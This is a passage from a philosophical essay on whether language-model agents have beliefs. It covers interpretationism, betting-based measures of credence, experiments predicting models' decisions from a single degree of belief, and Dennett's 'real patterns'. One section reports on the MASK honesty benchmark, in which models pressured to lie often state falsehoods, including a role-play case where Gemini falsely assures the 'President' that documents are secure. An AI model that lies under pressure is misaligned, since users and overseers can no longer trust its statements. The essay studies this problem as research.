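and *h* must be 0.5, whatever the prize is worth. (The agent must not care about the coin for its own sake.) She can now measure the value of the prize by asking how much the agent would pay for a ticket that wins it on heads.

| Interpretation | Most it would pay for the ticket on P | Most it would pay for the same prize on heads |
|---|---|---|
| P is 0.8 likely and the prize is worth 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
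| P is 0.4 likely and the prize is worth 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Offering the agent the coin ticket at 0.7 credits settles the matter, because an agent that values the prize at 1 credit would refuse and one that values it at 2 would accept. This assumes that each credit is worth as much to the agent as the last, which further coin bets can test.

Ramsey's approach grew into modern decision theory. Wilder cites the best-known result, Leonard Savage's theorem that anyone whose preferences are coherent enough must act as if maximising an expected value. The theorem yields a single set of probabilities only if we assume that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. But the fitter's hour might be worth more to the agent if P is true, since somebody may have to work on pump 7 if the spares really are the old size. The agent might then pay a high price for the ticket even if it thought P unlikely. A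 careful interpreter would therefore offer a prize that has nothing to do with seals.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report an argument by Keeling and Street that every standard way of directly measuring the probability an agent assigns to a claim is unreliable. Models generate text partly at random, which distorts the confidence they state. The agreement among repeated answers depends on settings that the user controls. The probability of the next token concerns a string of text, and nobody has a good general method for turning it into confidence in the claim that the text expresses.

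### When the goals change with the prompt

Ramsey's method compares several choices, so the agent's values have to stay the same across them. A mechanic's values usually do, and after watching her spend her own money for a year, we know roughly what her time and comfort are worth to her. But the maintenance agent may have instructions to cut costs on Monday and to avoid stoppages at any price on Tuesday. If it pays 0.8 for the ticket on P on Monday and 1.0 for the coin ticket on Tuesday, we can't combine the two prices, because the prize, an hour of the fitter's time, may have been worth 1 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday. Each new prompt adds an unknown, so ten choices under ten prompts give the interpreter ten conditions on eleven quantities, namely the probability of P and ten values of the prize.

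She could keep one prompt fixed and offer many choices to fresh copies of the agent, but the result would describe the agent only under that prompt. She could also write the values into the prompt, as Smolin and Wilder do in some of their experiments, for instance by stating how much worse one kind of error is than another. If the agent adopts the stated values, she knows *v* and can solve for *p*, but she can't assume that it does. An agent that is fairly sure of P and only half follows its instructions may make the same choices as one that is less sure and follows them fully.

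It is also unclear which goals to start from. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* treats a language model's goal as depending on its current task, but adds that in a broader sense the goal is to model text. If we start from the broader goal, the purchase might show only that the agent expects a purchase order to come next in this kind of text, and not that it believes anything about seals. An interpretation in terms of pumps and seals has a practical advantage, because the technician can use it to predict which part the agent will order. To predict this from "it will write what is likely to come next", she would first need to know what is likely.

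Interpreters also have to limit how a belief can lead to action. Smolin and Wilder point out that without such a limit, a single number can in principle encode any behaviour. Its digits could list everything the agent will ever do, and calling it a degree of belief would then explain nothing. In their model, therefore, the agent's tendency to choose an action has to rise steadily or fall steadily as its confidence increases.

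Philosophers disagree about whether some ties will remain after all this. Lewis thought that if two perfect but really different solutions survived the known constraints, that would only prove that we hadn't found all of them. Davidson was less troubled by ties, and compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures with different numbers. Doubling every value in the agent's accounts, including the value of a credit, would be a similarly harmless change. The two interpretations of the ticket differ more deeply, because they imply different choices if someone offered the agent the coin ticket. If the agent's goals always change too quickly for that offer to be meaningful, an interpretationist should probably say that there is no fact about whether it thinks P likely.

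### What the agent's design has to supply

Interpretationism requires behaviour that is rational enough to interpret, whatever machinery produces it. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a language model might represent the world but behave in too disorganised a way to have beliefs or desires. They also discuss Grace Helton's stricter demand that a believer be able to change its mind. Helton argues that believers ought to give up a belief in the face of strong counter-evidence, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't. Goldstein and Levinstein say that on these premises language models lack beliefs, although the argument may leave room for occurrent ones. The maintenance agent is in a better position than a model on its own, because it can correct line 214 when a photograph shows that the line is wrong, and act on the correction the following week.

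According to *AI Wellbeing*, Dennett also requires that treating a system as a believer explain it better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact does. If the maintenance agent did nothing but copy line 214 into a report every Friday, we could predict everything it did from a one-line description of its design, and ascribing beliefs to it would add nothing.

Davidson demanded much more, arguing in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that only a creature with language can have beliefs, and that it must also have the concept of belief. He thought that any believer must be capable of surprise, which involves noticing that something it believed was false. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket, turn the pocket out and find nothing, I can be surprised only if I have the idea of a belief that could be false. Davidson thought that a creature gets this idea only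 by communicating with others about a world they share.

Many philosophers find this requirement too strict, because it denies beliefs to dogs and babies. The maintenance agent might come closer to meeting it than a dog does. On receiving the photograph, it may write that it had listed the spares as the old size, that this was a mistake, and that other entries from the same count need checking. This is at least the verbal part of having the concept of error. Davidson would also ask whether the agent's words connect to seals as well as to other words. The agent receives stock counts and photographs, and its orders bring real parts to the factory, so its words are more connected to seals than those of a chatbot that only exchanges text.

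### Thermostats and chess computers

Without such demands, even very simple systems count as believers. In "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed beliefs to thermostats. On his account, a simple thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and it wants the room to be all right. He conceded that nobody needs to ascribe these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he thought that such a simple case makes it clearer what ascribing a belief involves. He also admitted that he meant to provoke people who regarded all talk of machine beliefs as sloppy.

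Some readers reject any theory on which thermostats have beliefs. DeVita objects that interpretivism, another name for interpretationism, ascribes too many mental states to systems such as language models, however coherent the resulting stories are. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) accept that very simple creatures can have attitudes on this view, but stress that it does not require consciousness, sentience or intelligence. Calling a simple device a believer in the interpretationist sense therefore claims less than readers might assume.

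Everyday speech doesn't help much to settle what counts as a believer. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Cappelen and Dever that starts from the remark that a language model *answered* a question. According to the argument, answering is an intentional act that makes sense only against a background of beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that the model answered, we are also justified in ascribing beliefs and intentions to it. But people also say that the thermostat thinks the room is warm, and few of them would defend the remark. Defenders of the argument need a reason to take talk of models answering literally, but not talk of thermostats thinking.

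Dennett offered such a reason in "True Believers" (1981). He pointed out that little in a simple thermostat ties its "beliefs" to rooms or temperature. The same device could control the water level in a tank, and its states would then be about water. He imagined improving the thermostat step by step, giving it several ways of detecting the temperature, then control over which fuel it burns, then the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer and check the house for draughts. With each addition, the device would suit fewer other jobs, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about the heating of this house. Dennett saw no sharp point in this series at which belief begins. The maintenance agent, which reads stock counts, orders parts and corrects its own file, is much further along the series than the simple thermostat.

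Dennett's favourite example of a machine with beliefs was a chess computer. Its opponent can rarely predict its moves from its program, let alone its circuits, but she can work out the best legal move and expect the computer to play it. She says that it wants to protect its queen and believes that her knight is a threat. For Dennett, the success of such predictions is enough to make the computer a believer, although all its beliefs are about chess. Davidson would disagree, because the computer has no language and doesn't understand that it could be mistaken.

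Chess programs now play much better than people, which complicates the example. An opponent who can't find the best move can't use the intentional stance to predict it, though she can still predict that she will lose. It would be odd to conclude that stronger programs have fewer beliefs. An interpretationist can avoid this conclusion by appealing to an ideal interpreter, who would know which move was best.

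Child's distinction between *pure* and *supplemented* interpretationism, which *AI Wellbeing* also reports, gives another way to set a stricter standard for belief. On the pure version, being interpretable as having a belief is sufficient for having it. The supplemented version adds background conditions. One could require that no simpler explanation works as well, which excludes the thermostat. Another could require that the system doesn't just look up its replies, which excludes Block's giant table. A condition like the second concerns how the system works inside, so adding it gives up part of what made interpretationism attractive.

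### When engineers can predict the agent from its design

Dennett's comparison between stances seems to have an awkward consequence. Suppose a technician can predict what the maintenance agent will do only by ascribing beliefs to it, and its engineers then learn to predict this from its design. If belief depends on the lack of a better method of prediction, the agent would stop believing P when the engineers learned to do this, although nothing about the agent had changed. Advances in neuroscience could likewise deprive the mechanic of her beliefs.

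The engineers may have found that the agent orders new seals whenever a retrieved line contains the word "old", whatever else the line says. That short rule predicts the orders better than any belief about seals does, including the order that follows a line about an old ladder. In that case, the engineers should conclude that the agent never had the belief and that the technician misinterpreted the agent.

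The engineers may instead be able to predict every order by running an exact copy of the agent on the same input. This method is perfectly accurate, but it doesn't compete with the technician's explanation. When the copy orders new seals, the engineers must run it again to find out what the agent would have done if the message had used different words. The technician already knows that the agent will keep ordering new seals, however people phrase their requests, until something persuades it that the spares fit.

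Dennett made a similar point with Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They might foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as she places an order for shares. But unless they also saw her as a believer, they would miss that she could have placed the same order through many other movements, with the same effect on the market. He thought the Martians would overlook something real, a claim he later developed in "Real Patterns".

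List reaches a similar result in *Can AI systems have free will?* without tying belief to prediction. Describing a computer as a device in which electricity flows through chips doesn't make it false that the computer is running a word processor. His test for whether a higher-level state helps explain what a system does is whether changing that state makes a systematic difference to what the system does. If correcting the agent's belief about the spares changes its orders, valuations and advice in the expected ways, the belief passes. A detailed description of the agent's activations may not identify anything that explains an order as well, because slightly different activations would have led to the same order. So the engineers' discovery rules out the belief only if they have found a better explanation at the same level as the belief.

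### Objective interpretationism

Goldstein and Lederman build this reliance on the better explanation into their definition of belief. On their view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Berger and Dung (2026) report in *Mask or Mind?* that the theory ascribing the beliefs has to score best on a combination of predictive accuracy, precision and tractability (roughly, how easy the theory is to use).

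The maintenance agent shows why all three matter. "It will do something sensible" is accurate but too vague to be useful. A complete simulation of the model is accurate and precise but hard to use. "It repeats whatever the file says" is easy to use and fits the stock reports, but it doesn't predict the agent's orders. If the agent is working properly, the best theory may be that it believes the spares are the old size and pump 7 takes the new size, and that it wants to keep the pump running. That theory covers its reports, its orders and its response to the photograph.

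Goldstein and Lederman call their view *objective interpretationism*. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which are real if and only if the best theory in geology needs them. He suggests that the data of psychology are behaviour, so beliefs and desires exist if and only if the theory that best accounts for behaviour includes them. Nobody says that the Earth merely behaves as if it had plates, and he thinks we should treat beliefs the same way, even in a system with no structured internal representations.

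Which theory best predicts the agent does not depend on who is watching it. An observer can't deprive the agent of beliefs by thinking of it as a filing cabinet, or give beliefs to a pump by growing fond of it. People can therefore be wrong about what the agent believes. This answers the objection that interpretationism makes belief depend on the observer, a worry that leads List to treat interpretation only as evidence.

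pauldfr's reply to the comment identifies a possible weakness in the analogy. We believe in tectonic plates partly because they push and grind against each other, and so cause earthquakes. If nothing inside the agent corresponds to its belief about the seals, it is less clear what does the causing. Goldstein could borrow List's test here and say that the belief makes a difference to the orders, although it is not a separate part of the machine. Someone who thinks that a cause has to be a part with a location will not accept this, and would have the same complaint about a dispositionalist's account of solubility.

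Tractability is harder to make objective. How easy a theory is to use depends on who is using it, and the Martians could easily use a complete simulation of the agent. If ease of use for them counted, the best theory of the agent, and of the mechanic too, might contain no beliefs. Goldstein and Lederman could instead measure tractability by something that doesn't depend on the user, such as the number of computational steps a prediction takes. A theory with beliefs would take far fewer steps than a simulation of billions of weights. But they would still need to say how many steps a theory must save to justify a small loss of accuracy, and a different answer could change whether systems that are only moderately predictable count as having beliefs.

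## Checking whether belief ascriptions predict a language model

If the maintenance agent believes P only when that hypothesis explains its behaviour well enough, we need to test how well the hypothesis explains it. One way is to estimate a system's belief from some of its answers, use the estimate to predict its other answers, and count the correct predictions. Smolin and Wilder did this for nine language models.

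### One number behind sixteen answers

They treat a degree of belief as a hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which each answer reflects imperfectly. Suppose a model thinks it fairly likely that a patient has kidney disease. That belief should affect the probability it states, whether it orders a test, and which bets it accepts. An observer who has seen some of these answers should be able to predict the rest. If the model has no settled view of the patient, one answer will be little help in predicting the next.

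Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's age, medical history and habits, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly work against the others. The model saw what one ordinary player could see and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read the materials of a social science experiment and judged whether one group would score higher than the other.

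Every model answered sixteen questions about each case. These are the kidney versions:

| Kind of question | Number | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | State the chance that the patient has the disease |
| Rating | 1 | Choose from five steps between "very unlikely" and "very likely" |
| Range | 1 | Choose one of five ranges of probability |
| Plain decision | 1 | Screen the patient or not |
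| Stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the chance is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
| Bet | 4 | Win 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient is ill, or lose 1 if not |
| Stated costs | 4 | Treat a missed case as 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as a needless screening |

The last three kinds match one another. A bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 breaks even when the chance of illness is one in three, so someone who wants points should accept it in exactly the cases where they would screen at a threshold of 33.3%.

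For each model and domain, Smolin and Wilder used most of the cases to learn how each kind of answer varies with *z*, and kept a fifth for testing. In the test cases, they estimated *z* from the first three answers to predict the thirteen decisions, then estimated it from the decisions to predict those three answers.

### From a degree of belief to a chance of acting

When the instructions set a threshold *t*, directly or through a bet or costs, the formula is

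logit Pr(act) = *a* + *b*(logit *z* − logit *t*).

The *logit* of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so a probability of 0.6, with odds of 0.6 to 0.4, has a logit of log 1.5. The number *a* measures a general readiness to act. The number *b* measures how sharply the system distinguishes beliefs above the threshold from those below it. If *b* were 0, the system's belief would make no difference to its actions.

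Suppose the maintenance agent thinks P is 0.6 likely, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2. Under its instructions, running out of usable seals is twice as bad as ordering new ones needlessly, so it should order if P is at least one-third likely. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5, which is three times the odds of 0.5 for a probability of one-third. Since *b* is 2, we square this ratio to get odds of 9 to 1 that the agent orders, or a probability of 0.90.

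Now suppose a needless order is three times as bad as running out. The threshold rises to 0.75, which has odds of 3. The ratio falls to a half, its square is a quarter, and the agent orders with probability 0.20. Its belief is the same in both cases. If *b* were 10, it would almost always order in the first case and almost never in the second. (Smolin and Wilder tested no threshold above one-third, so the 0.75 only illustrates the formula.)

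### Strong and weak models

The predictions' score measures how often they put two cases in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. Those models' chance of acting still rose with *z*, but weakly and with a lot of noise, whereas the strongest models acted nearly every time *z* passed a fixed point.

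The best models could also summarise their own beliefs. With a single stated probability, an observer could achieve over 90% of the predictive success possible with all the other answers. The earlier mismatches between models' words and bets would have suggested a worse result, although those experiments used older models and different tasks.

Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it wasn't framed as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study, showed little of this effect and followed the thresholds in its instructions most closely. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but do not hold them as probabilities. Similarly, a mechanic may know which of two pumps is more likely to fail and plan accordingly, yet give poor answers when asked for percentages.

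The main analysis was lenient because it fitted a separate *a* and *b* to each decision question. A model could therefore treat bets quite differently from thresholds and still score well, as long as it did so consistently. A stricter test used the formula above with one *a* and one *b* for all three kinds of instruction. The researchers fitted it on two kinds and predicted the third, then did the same with domains, and finally held out a kind and a domain together. Predictions for the strongest models remained accurate, accounting for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models became considerably worse.

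This success concerns the link between belief and action. Watching a model decide about kidney patients doesn't show an observer whom it suspects in a game of Werewolf, so they must estimate *z* from some of its answers about the game. They can then use the same formula to predict how it will vote. Similarly, people learn how a new colleague acts on her opinions long before they know all of them.

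### Answers that would have counted against belief

These results are informative only because they could have been different. A model might have given Ann a 40% chance of kidney disease and Ben a 10% chance, but favored screening more strongly for Ben. One such pair would mean little, but if pairs like this were as common as the opposite kind, the stated probabilities would not predict the decisions, and the scores would be near 0.5.

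A single number could also fail to describe a model if its three probability answers agreed with one another, and its decisions agreed with one another, but the answers had little relation to the decisions. An observer would then need two numbers, perhaps one for its probability answers and one for its decisions. Smolin and Wilder checked this by allowing a second hidden number. In another check, they let the answers vary with *z* along more flexible curves. Neither change detectably improved the predictions.

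Finally, a model might screen a patient when told to act at a 33.3% chance but refuse when told to act at 5%. No degree of belief explains this if the model is following its instructions. The lenient analysis could fit this pattern by fitting a different threshold to each question, but the single formula for all instructions could not.

Passing these tests does not prove that a model has beliefs. Yamin and colleagues, whose conditions the framework builds on, say that passing their own tests is closer to failing to refute a reported belief than to proving it. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. A representationalist, for example, could ask what inside the model corresponds to *z*. Interpretationists have fewer grounds for denying that the models have beliefs, but a simple medical calculator poses a problem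 for them. If it computes a risk of 12%, displays the figure and applies every threshold exactly, it would pass more easily than any language model. Interpretationists can count it as a very limited believer, like the thermostat, or require success over a wider range of behaviour.

The study covers only part of that range. Every unknown had a yes-or-no answer and each decision was independent of the others, so no model had to deal with the consequences of an earlier choice or revise it when new evidence arrived. The researchers also kept a case only if software could read all sixteen answers. This excluded 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, and the answers that remained may have been more orderly than the model's answers in general.

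### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning varies from run to run. To see how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each domain. Each model reasoned about each case five separate times, without having to give a probability. The researchers then asked the model for a probability five times from each piece of reasoning.

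Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers about one case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. In a further experiment, the researchers asked all sixteen questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, though these also predicted one another to some extent.

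Both the weights and the instance therefore have some claim to be the believer. Runs of one model tend to form similar beliefs, but each run can also form its own. If the manager wants to know what the maintenance agent believed when it ordered the seals, asking a new run is useful, but continuing from a copy of the run that placed the order would be better.

The experiment also suggests that the main scores may understate how well belief predicts action. Each of the sixteen questions came with an instruction to reason before answering, so some of the disagreement between the model's answers may have come from its beliefs changing as it reasoned.

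### A lie, a role or a change of belief

All these predictions assume that asking a question doesn't change the model's belief about the case. Tests of honesty make the same assumption about prompts that pressure a model to lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They ask about a proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it has a yes-or-no answer. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. They then give the model a reason to say something false, and count its statement as a lie if it contradicts the belief. No model in their main comparison, which covered models from early 2025 and before, was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases.

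Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claimed to offer new evidence, which could change a model's beliefs, and obviously fictional scenarios, which could invite pretence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that this is enough to classify a single transcript. In one MASK case, the prompt tells the model it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and that there has been an incident nobody else knows about. The President arrives, says he has heard of a possible breach, and asks whether the documents are secure.

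Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assured him that they were. MASK counts this answer as dishonest because it contradicts information in the prompt. But the model also described itself, in the style of a thriller, snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze. If it treated the prompt as a request for fiction, it was not lying.

This case belongs to a group in which the prompt supplies the facts. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes, MASK has no separate questions about belief for this group. It assumes that a model believes what the prompt tells it. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to meet such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly found MASK's prompts unconvincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Asking about realism may itself have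 raised the suspicion, but Gemini's reply to the President included stage directions even though no one had asked it about realism.

Smith and colleagues contrast this with a plain prompt telling Gemini that it is Qwen, another company's model. When a user tells Gemini to stop role-playing, it almost always drops a MASK character and identifies itself correctly. Under the Qwen prompt, it usually keeps saying that it is Qwen, and it drops the claim only after long questioning with strong evidence or something close to a trick. They conclude that the prompt really changes Gemini's belief about itself. If so, its false answer is an honest mistake, but a researcher who had first asked Gemini its name without the prompt would record the answer as a lie.

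Gemini might only be obeying the prompt. "Pretend you are Qwen" reportedly does not have the same lasting effect. This helps to answer the objection, but obedience could also explain the difference, since an instruction to pretend naturally ends when someone says to stop pretending, unlike an instruction about who one is. The evidence would be more persuasive if Gemini also acted on the identity, for instance by opening Qwen's documentation when it needed to check its own limits.

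In their own check, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o answer under pressure, then removed the pressure and asked it whether its statement was true. Its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases that counted as clearly honest or dishonest. This makes it unlikely that the prompts usually changed what the model believed, because it would then have stood by its statements. But a model that had been playing a role would also take back its statement afterwards, so the check does less to separate lying from role play.

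Smith and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the familiar problem of not knowing what a model wants. If a model only exchanges text, we also have few actions to compare with what it says. The maintenance agent's beliefs are easier to infer because it can order parts. Suppose a prompt states that the spares are the new size, and the agent repeats this to a technician. If it then orders new seals for a real repair, it probably does not believe what it said. If it plans to use the spares in the repair, it may have come to believe the prompt, although it may also regard the whole job as an exercise.

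Smith and colleagues accept that MASK can still be useful for comparing how readily different models say false things. Individual labelling errors matter less for such comparisons, provided that they do not favour one model.

### New names for new things

If models do have beliefs, these might explain something besides their decisions. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* looks at how models use names. It begins with a rival idea, which they call *bibliotechnism* and develop from the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, language models pass on human knowledge as libraries and printing presses do, without beliefs or intentions of their own.

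On this view, whatever a model writes gets its meaning from text that people wrote. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a photocopier, the copy is still about Shakespeare because of its connection to what the biographer wrote. Models also write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can get their meaning from human text too. They imagine a program that swaps the name in a sentence for another name from its data and produces "Plato was born in 1564". The sentence is false and possibly new, but it makes sense because the program preserves the structure of a sentence that made sense. Language models do this in a more complicated way. Their output usually makes sense, but it would be gibberish if they had been trained on gibberish.

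New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" had been involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, evidently meaning Robespierre. They assume that no text in its training data used that name for him. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. Nobody could have used the names for those parts before, because the picture did not exist.

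On a standard theory, people introduce a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. If models have intentions, the same theory applies to names they introduce. Otherwise, a defender of bibliotechnism has to explain what those names mean by appealing to some human's intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways to do this.

- **Trainers:** People who rate a model's answers may give its words a purpose. But models without this training also seem able to write meaningful text.
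- **Builders:** A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its maker intended the numbers to stand for temperatures. But two teams might build the same model for different purposes, and only one of them might intend it to converse.
- **Users:** The person who asks for a new name may intend it to refer to whoever fits the description. But a random process could produce the same request by chance.
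- **Readers:** The name may mean whatever a reader would take it to mean. But wind can form a word in the sand, and a frog might croak something like "rain" before wet weather, and neither would be using language.

They consider the appeal to readers the most promising, though still incomplete. They also have some sympathy for the view that such names refer to nothing, and claim only that the examples are some evidence for beliefs and intentions. Even this claim may depend too much on the reply about users. In every ordinary case, somebody did ask for the name. It is hard to judge whether "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if the model produced it in response to a request that nobody wrote, and someone who doubts that models have intentions may well say it would not.

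An interpretationist can use the example without settling what gives the name its meaning. Suppose the maintenance agent calls a crate of unusable seals "the Heron crate" in a report. A week later it leaves the Heron crate out of its stock valuation and asks the supplier to collect it. The staff can predict these actions by assuming that the agent believes the seals in that crate are useless.

### Choosing a fair rival

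How much a successful prediction supports a belief ascription depends on whether other explanations predict the same thing. Besides accuracy and ease of use, Lederman and Mahowald want an explanation to have *power*, meaning that it makes predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently. The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to is easy to use but lacks power, because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, sometimes seemed to understand people, but treating it as a table of stock replies explains its behavior better because that also predicts its mistakes.

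They think belief ascriptions work better for modern models. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will say that Lu teaches, does research and reads French. An explanation in terms of the training data and weights is correct, but nobody could use it to predict that answer. This comparison is a rather easy test for belief ascriptions, however, because someone who knows how people usually write about professors could predict the same answer without ascribing any belief to the model.

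A fair rival to the belief hypothesis should be specific enough to fail, use the same evidence and be tested on the same new cases. Smolin and Wilder report how much variation they can explain relative to a weak baseline, a constant guess at the average answer. A stronger baseline would predict a model's decisions directly from the patient's age and medical history. Another would use a different model's answers about the same patient. If these predicted the decisions as well as the model's own *z*, then *z* might only measure how ill the patient looks to any competent reader.

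The explanations are easiest to tell apart when the model is mistaken. If a model wrongly suspects an innocent player in Werewolf, its votes and bets should share the error. A rival explanation based on the transcript alone gives no reason to expect this. The branching experiment already gives the belief explanation some advantage. Two runs of one model were given the same case and reached different views, and each run's answers usually predicted its own decisions better than the other run's answers did. An explanation based only on the case has to predict the same decisions for both runs.

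A sceptic could base the rival prediction on the model's reasoning as well, and say that the model merely continues in line with what it has just written. This would predict the difference between the runs. But to predict bets and votes from that reasoning, the sceptic would have to work out what someone who accepted it would do, which is very close to ascribing a belief.

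## Using belief ascriptions without holding them true

A sceptic can predict a model's bets by working out what a believer would do, without saying that the model believes anything. Instrumentalists adopt this as a general policy. A technician who follows it uses the sentence "the agent believes P" to predict which seals a maintenance agent will order. She judges the sentence by how accurate her predictions are, and doesn't assert it in the way she would assert that pump 7 is running.

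Instrumentalists differ over whether belief ascriptions can be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three claims an instrumentalist might make: that no definite facts settle what people really believe, that beliefs are not robustly real, or that belief ascriptions are never true in the strictest sense. Only the last commits her to treating every ascription as untrue. Someone who thinks beliefs are not robustly real can still think many belief ascriptions are true.

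### Hard and soft instrumentalism

The encyclopedia gives W. V. Quine as an example of a hard instrumentalist, someone who denies that even people have beliefs. He held in 1960 that ascribing a belief is a kind of acting. We imagine ourselves in the state of mind that someone's behaviour suggests, then say what would come naturally to us in that state. We can do this even for a mouse. How faithful the performance must be depends on its purpose, so the same ascription may pass as true on one occasion and false on another. Quine meant to keep such talk in everyday life, but he thought a strict account of what reality contains should mention only the physical make-up and behaviour of organisms.

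The encyclopedia also cites a later passage that qualifies this. In it, Quine sees no real difference between saying that pain and anger are states of the body and saying that only the bodily states exist, just as it makes no difference whether physicists who find that a table is a swarm of molecules say that there are no solid tables or that solid tables are swarms of molecules. If the same is true of belief, a hard instrumentalist's denial that beliefs exist differs only in tone from a physical theory of belief. But Quine doubted that anyone could translate talk of belief into physical terms, so the passage may qualify his view of belief less than his view of pain.

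Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but informative. A lorry's centre of gravity is not a physical part of it, but its position helps determine whether the lorry tips over. One critic had objected that centres of gravity are plainly fictions, and another that they are plainly real. Dennett replied with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is well defined but useless. We take centres of gravity seriously because they help us describe real forces, and he thinks we should take beliefs seriously for a similar reason.

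*Eliminativists*, such as Paul Churchland, agree with hard instrumentalists that there are no beliefs. They expect neuroscience to replace our everyday theory of the mind, as chemistry replaced the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Hard instrumentalism is eliminativism plus the claim that talk of beliefs is useful. *Fictionalists* liken such talk to telling a story, whereas instrumentalists liken it to building a scientific model, though one person can hold both views.

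| View | Are there beliefs? | Is "the agent believes P" ever true? | Why say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | No | No | At most for convenience in casual talk |
| Hard instrumentalism | No | Not strictly | It helps people predict what the agent will do |
| Soft instrumentalism | Yes, in a weaker sense | Yes, as a statement about a pattern of behaviour | It helps people predict what the agent will do |
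| Fictionalism | No, or only in a reduced sense | As part of a story | The story is useful |

### When a pattern is real

To say what beliefs have in common with centres of gravity, Dennett needed a test for whether a pattern is really there. He printed six images of 900 dots each, all made by a program that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which gives five black bars, and then adds random errors. Some show clear bars with a few stray dots, but in the one with the most errors the bars are gone.

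Sending such an image by giving the colour of every dot in turn takes 900 bits. The clearer images can be sent in fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. For the worst image, the list of exceptions is so long that this description is no shorter. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever finds that description. Agreeing to call the worst image "F" and sending that one letter doesn't count, because a general code would need a name for every possible image of 900 dots, and most of the names would be about as long as the dot-by-dot list.

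He then applies the test to the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell switches on or off at every step according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. In principle, one could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. Someone who knew the grid was playing chess could then predict the behaviour of trillions of cells by looking for the best move. Her predictions would sometimes be wrong, unlike those calculated from the rule, but they would take far less work. Belief ascriptions can therefore be useful even when the physics is simple and fully known.

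### Two descriptions of 1,000 actions

The same calculation applies to the maintenance agent. Suppose the staff record whether it ordered a part on each of 1,000 occasions. Sending the record one occasion at a time takes 1,000 bits.

One description of the agent takes 200 bits in some agreed code. On this description, the agent believes that the spares are the old size and that pump 7 takes the new size, and it wants to keep the pumps running. The description predicts the right action 90% of the time, so the recipient also has to know which 100 predictions to reverse. Picking out one action in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and naming the mistakes one by one would therefore use up the whole saving. A better code takes advantage of the fact that mistakes are rare and that their order doesn't matter. If a fraction *e* of the predictions are wrong, an efficient code needs about

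*H*(*e*) = −*e* log<sub>2</sub> *e* − (1 − *e*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*)

bits for each action. When *e* is 0.1 this is 0.469, which makes 469 bits of corrections.

A rival description takes only 140 bits. On this description, the agent has no view about the size of the spares, believes that fresh seals are always better than stored ones, and wants to keep the pumps running. The description is right 88% of the time, and *H*(0.12) is 0.529.

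| Way of sending the record | Description | Actions or corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action by action | None | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Old-size description | 200 bits | 469 bits | 669 bits |
| Fresh-seals description | 140 bits | 529 bits | 669 bits |

Both descriptions take well under 1,000 bits, so both patterns are real by Dennett's test, and neither description beats the other. Both predict that the agent will order new seals for pump 7. When a pump that takes the old size needs a seal, the old-size description predicts that the agent will use a spare, while the fresh-seals description predicts that it will place an order. If their mistakes never coincide, their predictions differ for 220 of the 1,000 actions, and the old-size description is right about 120 of those.

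### What to conclude from a tie

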